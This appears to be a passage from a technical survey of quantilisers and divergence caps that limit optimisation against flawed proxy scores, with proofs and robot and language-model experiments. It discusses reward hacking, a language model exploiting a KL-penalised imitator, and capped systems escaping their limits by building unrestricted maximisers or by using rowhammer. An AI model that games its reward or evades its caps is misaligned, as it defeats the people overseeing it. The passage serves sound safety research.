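For an agent that acts over many steps, a designer also has to decide whether to keep its actions or the situations it reaches close to the reference. The choice matters because an agent can change its actions constantly and still reach the same situations, while changing a single action can leave it in situations the reference almost never reaches. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore apply the penalty to state occupancy, which is how often the agent is in each situation. They prove that optimising a proxy with a χ²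 penalty on occupancy can guarantee an improvement in the unknown true reward.

The occupancy penalty is estimated by training a second network to distinguish situations the agent encounters from those the reference encounters. In tests that included some environments from Pan and colleagues' study, occupancy penalties gave a higher true reward than penalties on actions every time. Results with χ² were less sensitive to the penalty's strength than those with KL, and χ² often gave a higher true reward.

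*Rényi divergence* connects all of these measures through a parameter α, called the order:

Dα = log(Eγ[w^α]) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes KL. At α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* derives the rule with the highest average score for a given limit on Dα. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring options, the rule is

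P(a) ∝ γ(a) · max(U(a) − t, 0)^(1/(α − 1))

where t is a cut-off that depends on the limit. At α = 2, an option 20 points above the cut-off gets twice the weight of an option 10 points above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, it would get 22,000 times the weight. As α grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and every option above the cut-off gets the same weight, so the rule becomes a quantiliser.

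The paper also proves that, for some heavy tails but not for power laws, a limit on Dα keeps the average score bounded. This rules out the manoeuvre in Theorem 1 but doesn't imply that true value improves.

In one experiment, the researchers made a reward heavy-tailed by raising it to a high power. Under a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's rating of the outputs rose and then collapsed. Under Dα penalties with α from 2 to 10, the rating mostly rose and levelled off. Every run used the same penalty coefficient, and Dα never falls as α rises, so the higher-order penalties restrained the model more. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from weaker optimisation rather than from the form of the penalty.

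### When a gain in score guarantees a gain in true value

Bakshi and Bose derive a guarantee for designers who know only how much errors vary. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error under the reference. Their first lemma is

| gain in score − gain in true value | ≤ σ · √χ²

where each gain is the average under the rule minus the average under the reference. The difference between the two gains is the rise in average error:

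EP[e] − Eγ[e] = Eγ[(w − 1) · e] = Eγ[(w − 1) · (e − ē)]

Here ē is the average error under the reference. Subtracting it from e doesn't change the average of the product, because w − 1 averages zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. These are √χ² for w − 1 and σ for e − ē, which proves the lemma.

No smaller bound holds in general, because the two sides are equal when each option is overrated in proportion to its extra weight, w − 1. In the earlier example, an error of 10,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁸ has a standard deviation of 1. Raising its probability to 10⁻³ gives a χ² of 100, so the lemma limits the false gain to 10, which is also the actual false gain.

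A rule's guaranteed gain in true value is therefore its gain in score minus σ√χ². If scores are standard normal and σ is 0.3, best-of-100 guarantees a gain of 2.51 − 2.11 = 0.40, while the quantiliser with q = 0.01 guarantees no gain because 2.67 − 2.98 is negative.

Bakshi and Bose then find the rule with the best guarantee:

w = max(0, (U − c)/λ)

The constant λ is the strength of a χ² penalty, and c is a cut-off that makes w average 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The designer should keep lowering it until

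λ · √χ² = σ

The left side is how fast the average score rises as √χ² increases, and the right side is how fast the worst-case error rises. Once the right side exceeds the left, each further step adds more possible error than score. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule uses similar reasoning.

There is a simpler way to find the cut-off. Since w averages 1, λ must equal the average of max(U − c, 0) under the reference. The stopping rule then says that the standard deviation of max(U − c, 0) should equal σ. The formula for the best quantiliser uses the same excess over a cut-off, but sets its average equal to k. With the best cut-off, the guaranteed gain is the average of max(c − U, 0), the amount by which ordinary options fall short of c. For standard normal scores, this gives:

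| Error's standard deviation | Cut-off | χ² | Gain in score | Guaranteed gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 49 | 2.52 | 1.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 7.8 | 1.81 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 3.0 | 1.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | −1.19 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| 1.0 or more | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, best-of-100 would do almost as well, with a guaranteed gain of 1.81.

The last row shows that no gain can be guaranteed once the error's spread reaches the score's. If the two spreads are equal, the options may all have the same true value and differ in score only because of error, in which case no selection rule could produce a gain.

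Searching harder can also eliminate the guaranteed gain. Suppose a planner draws N plans and executes the one with the highest score. Relative to picking one of those plans at random, this choice has a √χ² of √(N − 1). With standard normal scores and σ = 0.1, the guaranteed gain is 1.5 for 100 plans, 0.1 for 1,000 and −6.1 for 10,000. The top score grows very slowly with N, but the allowance for error grows roughly as √N. The optimal rule never has a negative guarantee, because it can always use the reference.

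In the hospital example, the standard deviation is 2.8 for scores and 5.0 for errors, so a designer who knew only σ shouldn't search at all. Yet the quantiliser guarantees a true value of 4.8, compared with 3.1 for the managers. This guarantee depends on knowing that no option's true value exceeds its score, which can't be inferred from σ.

Comparisons don't determine the units of true value, so Bakshi and Bose choose units in which the score matches true value as closely as possible on average. The error's standard deviation is then √(1 − ρ²) times the score's, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value among the options considered. A gain can be certified if and only if ρ is positive, and the designer needs a lower limit on ρ to choose the cut-off. For σ = 0.3 and a score with a standard deviation of 1, ρ must be at least 0.95. The theorem then guarantees that true value won't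 fall, but doesn't guarantee that it will rise by any particular amount.

They also estimate how many comparisons a designer needs to certify any gain when scores are weighted sums of known features. The number grows in proportion to how much more widely the planner's options vary than the compared options did. They used Anthropic's Claude for these derivations and say they reviewed all of its work. The lemma, at least, is short enough to check by hand.

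### The caps side by side

In the table, k is the error's mean and σ is its standard deviation, both under the reference. The Rényi bound comes from Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz. The bound uses p = α/(α − 1) and M = (Eγ[|e|^p])^(1/p). M measures the typical size of the error, and a larger p gives large errors more weight. The bound for KL with thin tails is a standard result.

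| Cap | Quantity limited | Assumption about the error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | Largest ratio, 1/q | Never negative | Average error at most k/q |
| Best-of-n | Largest ratio, n | Never negative | Average error at most nk |
| Best-of-n | χ², (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | Finite σ | Average error rises by at most σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1) |
| Soft best-of-n, scores from 0 to R | Largest ratio, N/(1 + (N − 1)exp(−R/β)) | Never negative | Average error at most k times that ratio |
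| χ² cap | χ² ≤ C | Finite σ | Average error rises by at most σ√C |
| Rényi cap of order α | Dα ≤ d | Finite M | Average error at most M · exp(d/p) |
| KL cap | KL ≤ d | Tails no heavier than a normal distribution's | Average error rises by at most σ√(2d), with σ taken from that normal distribution |
| KL cap | KL ≤ d | Heavy-tailed | None |

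## When the cap does not protect

Most of these bounds cover a single choice, and all of them are relative to a reference distribution. A correct bound can therefore still allow a disaster, for instance if the system chooses many times or if the reference distribution is itself unsafe.

### Many choices, one harm

A quantiliser's 1/q limit applies to each choice separately. Over T choices the limits multiply, so a particular sequence of options can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely as it is under the reference. With q = 0.1, a sequence of ten choices can become up to ten billion times as likely.

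Suppose hospital managers postpone routine check-ups in one week out of ten, which frees time for new patients. Missing one week does no harm, but patients suffer if the hospital misses ten weeks in a row. If the managers decide each week independently, they will postpone check-ups for all ten weeks in one ten-week period out of ten billion. If postponing has the highest score, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 that decides week by week will postpone them every week.

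Taylor illustrates the problem with two games. In each game, the system picks a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. The reference distribution is uniform. Quantilising each game separately at 12.5% always gives two numbers above 0.875. The reference produces such a pair once in 64 tries, so if only these pairs do harm, the system does 64 times as much harm as the reference. The system could instead sample from the top 12.5% of pairs ranked by total, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. Only one in eight of these has both numbers above 0.875, so the system does 8 times as much harm as the reference, which is within the bound.

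Quantilising the pair lowers the average total from 1.875 to 1.667. The loss is much larger with more choices. With 100 independent choices and standard normal scores, quantilising each choice at 1% gives an average total of 267 but allows a joint density ratio of 10²⁰⁰. Quantilising whole sequences at 1% limits the ratio to 100 and gives an average total of 27. Quantilising each choice separately can also limit the joint ratio to 100, but q would have to be about 0.955 for each choice, and the average total would be only 10.

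For language models too, it matters whether the cap applies to whole answers or to single tokens. Choosing the best of 100 complete answers makes no answer more than 100 times as likely. If a rule could instead double the probability of each token, it could make a 1,000-token answer 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely.

Quantilising each choice separately is safe if the total harm is the sum of the harms from each choice. Each choice, and therefore the whole sequence, then does at most 1/q times its usual harm. But Taylor warns that this assumption can be dangerous. She imagines a system that buys or sells one Google share every minute, where the reference buys half the time and sells half the time. Another computer records every purchase as 0 and every sale as 1. After a million trades it runs the file as a program, and a certain series of trades would make that program a hostile AI.

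No trade in that series is more than twice as likely as usual, so under the additive assumption the system does at most twice the usual harm. But a trader who flipped coins would write that program only about once in 2^1,000,000 attempts. Taylor argues that a designer who assumed additive harm would have no objection to a system that wrote the program, though she doesn't think that quantilising each trade separately would produce it.

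### Limiting the situations an agent reaches

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, extended the quantiliser to agents that act over time. She uses a finite Markov decision process. This model has a finite number of situations, and the next situation depends only on the current one and the agent's action. She assumes that each situation has a fixed hidden penalty, and that the total harm is a weighted sum over time of the penalties for the situations the agent passes through.

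Let Z(s) be the share of time that a policy spends in situation s, weighted in the same way, and let Z₀(s) be the share under the reference policy. If the reference policy's penalty averages at most k, a *quantilal* policy is one that maximises

(average reward) − k · max Z(s)/Z₀(s)

This has the same form as a quantiliser's worst-case value, but it compares the time spent in each situation, so the ratios don't multiply from one step to the next. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's occupancy penalty limits the same quantity with a χ² divergence.

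Kosoy proves that a quantilal policy needs to depend only on the agent's present situation and the step number, not on how the agent got there. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. If the weights shrink by a constant factor at each step, the policy doesn't need the step number either, and a computer can find one in time polynomial in the size of the model. The problem is then not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

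The protection depends on what the designer counts as a situation. If the hospital's model records only whether check-ups took place this week, it puts the managers in the "postponed" situation 10% of the time. An agent that always postpones then has a ratio of 10, which may look acceptable. If the model also counts consecutive missed weeks, the managers reach a tenth in a row in only one week in ten billion. The same agent then has a ratio close to ten billion, and the penalty rules it out for any realistic k.

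Recording the whole history would cover the share trades as well. But the model would then need a separate situation for every possible history, around 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ in total, and an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in that number would be too slow to use. Kosoy's results also assume that the designer knows how the environment works. She left the case where the agent has to learn this for future work.

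### When ordinary actions have large consequences

The quantiliser's bound accounts for hidden harm but not hidden benefit. Taylor notes that most ordinary actions might be either very good or very bad because of butterfly effects, where a small event has large consequences much later. The good and the bad may cancel out under the reference, but a quantiliser might keep most of the bad and lose the good. MIRI lists this among the cases where her paper shows that quantilisers behave poorly.

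Suppose half of all ordinary actions do hidden harm of 1,000 and the other half do hidden good of 1,000. These effects average to zero, but k is 500 because it counts only the harm. At q = 0.1 the bound allows a loss of 5,000, which is more than any action can cause, so it gives no protection. If the harmful half scores slightly higher, the quantiliser picks only harmful actions and loses 1,000 every time.

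That loss occurs only if an action's score is linked to whether its distant consequences are good or bad. If sending a reminder letter changes the weather a year later, there is no obvious reason why reminders that shorten the waiting list should cause worse weather than others. Without such a link, the good and bad consequences still cancel out among the selected actions. The worry is more serious if a very capable system could predict these consequences and they affected its score. Imitation avoids the problem in either case. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice.

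### Imitators that allow what people never do

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their own environment, ask where a trusted distribution would come from. The usual answer is a model trained to imitate people, but such a model may produce harmful options that those people would not. A model trained on human text and asked for an outstanding biologist's plan might instead write as a well-meaning person with poor judgement, or as a fictional AI that only pretends to help. These answers may be rare in ordinary samples, but a small q makes the impressive-looking ones more likely to be chosen.

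Training teaches an imitator to give reasonable probability to everything the person does, but doesn't prevent it from giving some probability to things the person never does. Suppose a person never deletes files without asking, but a model of that person does so 1 time in 1,000. The KL divergence, measured over the person's own actions, is only 0.001 nats, so the model is an excellent predictor of what the person does. But a quantiliser with q = 0.001 that uses this model as its reference could delete files without asking every time. No finite bound holds relative to the person, even though the 1/q bound holds relative to the model.

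Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that even an ideal learner would have this problem in unfamiliar situations. Their ideal learner is a Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could describe the person's behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and then reweights them by how well they predict what the person does.

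A program that predicts the person well can be given an extra instruction to maximise the reward once a certain event has occurred. If this instruction takes Δ bits, the modified program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until the event, so data about the person from before then doesn't change this ratio. The same applies to every program the imitator assigns weight to, so once the event occurs, at least about 2^−Δ of the imitator's weight is on programs that maximise the reward.

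An optimiser can then switch to near-maximal reward with a KL divergence of about Δ bits over its whole lifetime. Δ is small if the reward and the event are simple to describe, and it doesn't depend on how long the agent acts. Suppose Δ is 500 bits and a developer allows an average divergence of 0.001 bits per action. Over a million actions the agent can use 1,000 bits, twice what the switch requires.

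Quantilising each action separately has the same weakness, because 500 choices at q = 0.5 allow a joint ratio of 2⁵⁰⁰. Quantilising a whole lifetime of actions at q = 0.01 would keep the ratio far lower but lose most of the benefit of optimising, as with the 100 choices above.

More data about the person helps only a little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so Δ rises, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

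The theorem is about an ideal learner that no computer could run. It also shows only that a policy with near-maximal reward exists within the limit, and training might not find that policy. The result is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues did find that a language model trained with a KL penalty exploited the fact that its imitator still assigned some probability to simple behaviour. They call this outcome bad but not catastrophic.

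A different measure of distance wouldn't necessarily help. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest change in the probability of any event, so with a limit of 1%, a system could do something catastrophic 1% of the time, even if the reference were a perfect copy of a person who never does it.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, a principle they summarise as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Suppose three plausible models of a person give an action probabilities of 0, 10% and 20%. A Bayesian imitator takes a weighted average of these, while a cautious one can use the lowest figure for each action, here zero, and hand the decision to the person with whatever probability is left over. Any finite cap on the density ratio then rules this action out, because a finite multiple of zero is still zero.

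*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives formal guarantees for an imitator that asks for help. They imply that the imitator would cause no event that the person would not, though the person might cause events that the imitator would not. The guarantees hold only if the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, and if the correct model of the person has enough weight at the start. The exact method is intractable, so Cohen and colleagues could not test their proposal in practice.

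### Errors on common options

Staying close to ordinary options helps little if the score is inaccurate for those options. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with five possible outputs and two flawed scores.

| Output | Reference | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
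| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates the two rarest outputs, while score B overrates the most common one. True value averages 0.3085 under the reference. A quantiliser would get these averages:

| q | True value with score A | True value with score B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.36 | 0 |
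| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0 |

With score A, a moderate cap more than doubles true value and prevents the later collapse. With score B, even mild optimisation lowers true value, except for an initial rise of 0.001 when only output e is dropped. Best-of-n sampling with score B also lowers true value, to 0.18 with two samples and 0.05 with four.

The correlation between score and true value under the reference is 0.93 for score A and −0.43 for score B. Under a very strong KL penalty, optimisation raises true value if this correlation is positive and lowers it if the correlation is negative. So before choosing a cap, a designer needs some evidence that the score is positively correlated with true value on ordinary options.

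Distance alone doesn't determine how much harm an error does. The paper gives another example with three equally likely outputs, all worth 0, but one is scored 1. Raising the probability of a correctly scored output to 70%, and lowering the other two to 15% each, gives a KL divergence of 0.280 and reduces the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the overrated output's probability to 40% gives a divergence of only 0.013 but increases the average error to 0.40.

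Errors on common options are the easiest to find. Ten random samples from the five-output example would include output a 99.9% of the time. If the designer measures how much the score overrates ordinary outputs, they will find that k is 0.45, and the formula for the best quantiliser then gives q = 0.995, which is almost pure imitation. But this works only if the people checking the samples recognise that output a is bad. If they like flattery as much as the people whose judgements trained the score, they will approve the flattering answers too.

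### The temptation to loosen the cap

Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantiliser's designer can keep lowering q, which seems to improve performance but increases risk, until a "(possibly sudden) failure". Suppose one option in a million is disastrous, the disastrous options score higher than all the others, and the other scores follow a standard normal distribution. A developer starts at q = 0.1, lowers q tenfold at a time and runs 100 trials at each value.

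| q | Average score, apart from disasters | Chance of disaster per choice | Chance of seeing one in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 in 100 | 63% |

The developer has an 89% chance of getting through the first three settings without seeing a disaster. Each change will have looked like a clear improvement, which makes the next one easier to justify.

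The underlying risk rises more predictably than the developer's experience suggests. The top 0.1% of options lies inside the top 1%, so lowering q tenfold can't make the quantiliser more than ten times as likely to pick any given option. If 300 trials at one setting produce no disaster, the developer can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below about 1% at that setting, and therefore below about 10% after a tenfold cut in q. This calculation shows how little the clean trials prove, but it doesn't remove the commercial or competitive pressure to go ahead anyway.

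### Successors without a cap

A capped system might build an uncapped one. Demski and Garrabrant think quantilisers are unlikely to "tile", meaning that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep its choice rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

Armstrong raises a similar worry, arguing that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* thought a more common problem would be a satisficer building a maximising helper to gather resources. The helper might carry on unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its target. Another comment describes a rule against unleashing or becoming "a maximiser or something similar" as very tricky to code.

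A satisficer can also choose a whole strategy in advance instead of deciding one step at a time. In the game-show example, such an agent would plan from the start to turn down nine paperclips and wait for ten, so it wouldn't need to rewrite itself. Armstrong took this to mean that it would often behave like a maximiser already. But it isn't a pure maximiser, because when several strategies meet the target, it can still choose among them in its original way.

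Taylor replies that a quantiliser will rarely hand a task to a maximiser if people rarely do. This argument is convincing for a single decision but weaker for a system that runs for a long time. If a quantiliser has a 1 in 10,000 chance of delegating at each decision, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 10,000 independent decisions. After that, a maximiser may be making the choices, and the original cap offers no further protection.

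Kosoy's approach could help if the designer's model treats "an unrestricted maximiser is running" as a separate situation. The approach would then penalise the policy for time spent in that situation, even if it got there through ordinary steps. The designer would still have to specify what counts as an unrestricted maximiser.

### Quantilisers as optimisers with few output bits

Another objection is that a quantiliser with q = 2⁻ⁿ is roughly equivalent to a perfect optimiser that can output only about n bits. This assumes that the reference distribution assigns a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ to a strategy that takes n bits to describe.

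Under that assumption, the quantiliser does about as well as the limited optimiser or better. The best n-bit strategy has enough probability to fill the top 2⁻ⁿ by itself, and only better strategies can take its place there, so whatever the quantiliser picks scores at least as high as that strategy.

The limited optimiser can match the quantiliser in turn. A short program can generate a list of random-looking strategies, about one in 2ⁿ of which belongs to the top fraction. A strategy from the top fraction will almost certainly appear within a small multiple of 2ⁿ entries, so its position takes only slightly more than n bits to write down. The optimiser can output that position with a short instruction to carry out the strategy there.

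The critic who made this argument concluded that quantilisers are a failure, because MIRI's researchers had already considered restricting an AI's inputs and outputs to control it, and were generally not satisfied with the idea.

How small q must be for a quantiliser to be useful depends on the reference distribution. If a coffee-making robot's reference distribution consists of random motor commands, nearly every option leaves it twitching on the floor, and q has to be extremely small before the robot does anything useful. But if the reference is people steering the robot with a joystick, and they manage to make coffee half the time, a quantiliser with q = 0.25 can succeed every time. This is equivalent to an optimiser with 2 bits of output, which is only enough to choose among four human attempts.

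The commenter who gave the robot example added that the two designs may work differently internally, so one may be more likely than the other to use rowhammer, a technique that alters a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Limiting which option a system chooses doesn't restrict what it does while choosing.

The cap protects much less on tasks at which people almost never succeed. Let p be the probability that an option drawn from the reference solves the task properly, and h the probability that it gets an equally high score through a disastrous shortcut. If q is small enough that the quantiliser picks only options with that score, it takes the shortcut in h/(p + h) of cases. If h is one in ten million and people succeed half the time, the quantiliser takes the shortcut about once in five million choices. If people succeed only once in a million attempts, it takes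 the shortcut once in 11 choices.

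## Experiments with capped optimisers

### Early tests of quantilisers

A good test of a cap runs an uncapped optimiser, a capped one and the reference on the same task. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues ran an early test on a board of 25 squares. The agent moves one square at a time and collects the reward of the square it stands on. Goal squares are worth 0.9 per step and empty ones 0.1. One faulty square shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing.

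The uncapped agent used Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward each move leads to. On a board with four goal squares, it spent nearly all of a million steps on the faulty square, and its true reward averaged about 0.01. The quantiliser checked every square, picked one at random from those showing a reward above a threshold, and stayed there. Its true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, compared with 0.22 for a random square. The cap did not lower the score, because the goal squares score nearly as much as the faulty one. But the quantiliser still has about a one in five chance of picking the faulty square and staying there permanently.

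With a single goal square, an ideal quantiliser would find it half the time and average 0.45. The tested versions averaged 0.38, 0.13 and 0.05. All three thresholds should have selected the same two squares, so the practical agent evidently differed from the ideal one.

Carey quantilised human demonstrations in three games. In Mountain Car, the score was how far right the car was, and the true measure was how quickly it reached the finish. In Hopper, the score was how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, and the true measure was how long and how far it hopped. In Video Pinball, the score was the game's points, and the true measure subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Each quantiliser learned to imitate only the demonstrations in the top fraction q by score, with q between 0.01 and 0.5.

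The quantilisers achieved a higher true reward than an uncapped reinforcement learner in all three games. In Hopper, the quantiliser with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but those with larger values of q did not. In the other two games, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only the pinball game meets the assumption behind the quantiliser's guarantee, because its hidden penalty can't be negative. The weak results there may be due to a shortage of data. This kind of quantiliser has fewer demonstrations to learn from as q shrinks, and the top 1% is 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only about four in pinball.

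### Robot planners that search against learned scores

Bakshi and Bose tested a wider range of caps on simulated robots. Their reference is a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step the planner creates 256 noisy variations on what the cloned policy would do over the next 20 steps. A scorer fitted to comparisons rates each variation. The planner then averages the variations, weighting each by exp(score/λ), carries out the first action of that average and starts again. A smaller λ means a harder search, as it does under a KL penalty. Bakshi and Bose call λ = 3 gentle and λ = 0.01 hard. In the main tests, the planner used the true simulator to predict the effects of its actions, so poor predictions couldn't cause the failures.

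Two of the tasks use walking robots, a cheetah and a hopper, and crowd workers had compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each robot. In the other tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. A program that makes noisy judgements supplied most of the labels for the arm, and the two researchers also compared several hundred pairs of clips without seeing the true ranking. The true measure is the simulator's own reward, added up over an episode.

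| | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Planner without search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Hard search, perfect scorer | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Hard search, learned scorer | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, χ² weights | 364 | 303 | 480 | 211 | 448 |
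| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
| Calibrated rule | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Performance fell most with the human labels. Hard search returned 216, 76% below the cloned policy, and never opened the drawer in 20 runs, whereas the cloned policy opened it in all 10 of its runs. Yet the scorer trained on those labels had the highest held-out accuracy of any scorer, 0.97. Accuracy across the exploited settings ranged from 0.75 to 0.97.

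Bakshi and Bose traced part of this failure to the 55 of the 300 pairs that the labeller couldn't decide. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when they trained a scorer on all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when they trained it on only the decided pairs, also in their true order. The planner chooses among 256 slightly different plans, so it depends on the close comparisons that a person finds hardest. Held-out accuracy on the decided pairs doesn't measure how well the scorer handles those comparisons.

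The experiments also measured how well each scorer ranked the planner's own variations. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of those variations. The hopper scorer looked much worse on its labelled data, with a per-step correlation of 0.08, but its correlation with the variations' true returns was 0.66.

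Harder search sometimes helped. On the window task, it raised the return from 295 without search to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. With 2,000 labels, it no longer did damage on the drawer task, where it scored 948, but on the plate task it scored only 319, even less than with 500 labels. The hopper results need careful interpretation, because hard search with a perfect scorer also did worse than the cloned policy. A 20-step plan is too short to show that the robot will fall over later.

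### Setting the cap from 100 comparisons

Applying the worst-case rule described earlier requires knowing the spread of the scorer's errors among the options it ranks. Estimating this spread from the disagreement between several scorers underestimated it by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes.

Bakshi and Bose therefore rank 100 pairs of the planner's own variations and count the share c that the scorer puts in the same order. If scores and true returns are jointly normal, their correlation is

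ρ = sin(π(c − ½))

and the errors have √(1 − ρ²) times the spread of the scores. If the scorer agrees on 80 pairs, ρ is 0.81 and the ratio is 0.59, which allows a moderate search. At 60 pairs, ρ is 0.31 and the ratio is 0.95, so the planner hardly searches, and at 50 or fewer it doesn't search at all. In the main tests, a program with access to the true returns ranked the pairs, which nobody could do for a real robot.

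The researchers repeated the calibration with five separate sets of pairs. The arm completed all 50 runs of the drawer task and all 50 of the plate task, with average returns of 94% and 86% of the cloned policy's. Hard search with the same five scorers succeeded in 8 of 10 drawer runs and 6 of 10 plate runs. With the human-label scorer, all five calibrations led the planner not to search.

The cloned policy needs no scorer and did better on both tasks, so those percentages are less impressive than they sound. Noise in the planner's variations explains part of the shortfall, since a planner that doesn't search loses about 5%. But the calibrated planner did worse than the one that doesn't search, slightly on the drawer and by 92 points on the plate. It beat the cloned policy only on hopper, by 37 points, which is hardly more than the standard error of the cloned policy's average (32).

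The rule also restricted the search too much where the scorer was useful. On cheetah it returned 357, compared with 480 for a gentle search at a fixed temperature and 521 for the automatic temperature. On the window task it gained less than a harder search would have.

In another test, Bakshi and Bose measured this trade-off at single decisions, giving the worst-case rule the exact error spread at 2,042 states. The rule lost no true return at any state and gained between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations on average, depending on the setting. Standard hard search gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings but lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state. A planner that chooses at every step of an episode has many chances to reach such a state.

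The calibration cannot detect a bias that the scorer shares with the person ranking the pairs, and this caused failures on the drawer task. When the researcher whose labels had trained the scorer also ranked the 100 pairs, the planner relied on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the planner barely searched and opened the drawer in every run.

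Ties made this worse because both people left about 70% of the pairs undecided, and the scorer agreed with them more often on the clearer pairs that remained. After a correction for ties, the first researcher's rankings also gave 10 successes out of 10. Independent mistakes in the rankings are less dangerous, because they lower the measured agreement and make the planner more cautious.

### How the other fixes did

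χ² weights alone did little for the arm. Bakshi and Bose plotted true return against √KL, the planner's distance from its unsearched variations, and the results for each task lay near a single curve, whichever weights the planner used. At equal distance the two kinds of weights gave similar true returns, so χ² weights helped mainly by making the planner move less. The theoretical case for χ² concerns rare, enormous errors, and a search over 256 similar plans may seldom meet one.

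The cautious ensemble averages the ratings of five scorers and subtracts one standard deviation as a penalty. It raised the return on the drawer from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels but hardly helped with human labels, and it did nothing for the plate. Bakshi and Bose think the planner can go wrong in two ways, though they haven't proved the mechanism. With synthetic labels, hard search moved the arm to a part of the workspace missing from the data. The five scorers' ratings differed there, so the penalty worked. On the plate and with human labels, the planner seems to have switched repeatedly to plans that looked slightly better but didn't hold up when it replanned. The scorers gave those plans similar ratings, so the penalty didn't help.

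Labelling clips from the planner's own episodes helped more than any of these caps. Bakshi and Bose spent half of a 500-label budget this way. Hard search then returned 834 on the drawer task, up from 504. The cautious ensemble returned 975, which made it the only method with 500 labels to beat the cloned policy on that task.

Capping the number of samples was no safer by itself. Another scorer, trained on 500 pairs, picked the best of N noisy copies of the cloned policy's action, and this was compared with taking one noisy action. By N = 16, the return had fallen from 755 to 530 on the drawer task and from 878 to 375 on the plate task. With 2,000 pairs, best-of-N was better than one noisy action at every N tested.

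Most of these averages come from only ten runs, with small networks and simulated robots. Harder search also lowered the return when the planner used a learned model to predict the effects of its actions, and when the scorer used camera images, so the problem doesn't depend on the idealised set-up.

### Tuning best-of-n for language models

On the robot tasks, true return followed three kinds of curve as search got stronger. It rose and then fell on cheetah and hopper, fell from the start on the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, and rose throughout on the window task. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) derive the same three curves for best-of-n and related rules, along with the fall and recovery mentioned earlier. They argue that the curve can change direction at most once, which would make the best setting easy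 to find.

They state this for any bounded true value, which is too general. Suppose the true value is 1 for outputs between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. The expected true value of the highest-scoring output is 0.09 for one draw, 0.72 for 20, 0.30 for 250 and 0.99 for 5,000, so the curve turns twice, first down and then back up. For best-of-n, the result does hold if the average true value changes direction at most once as the score rises.

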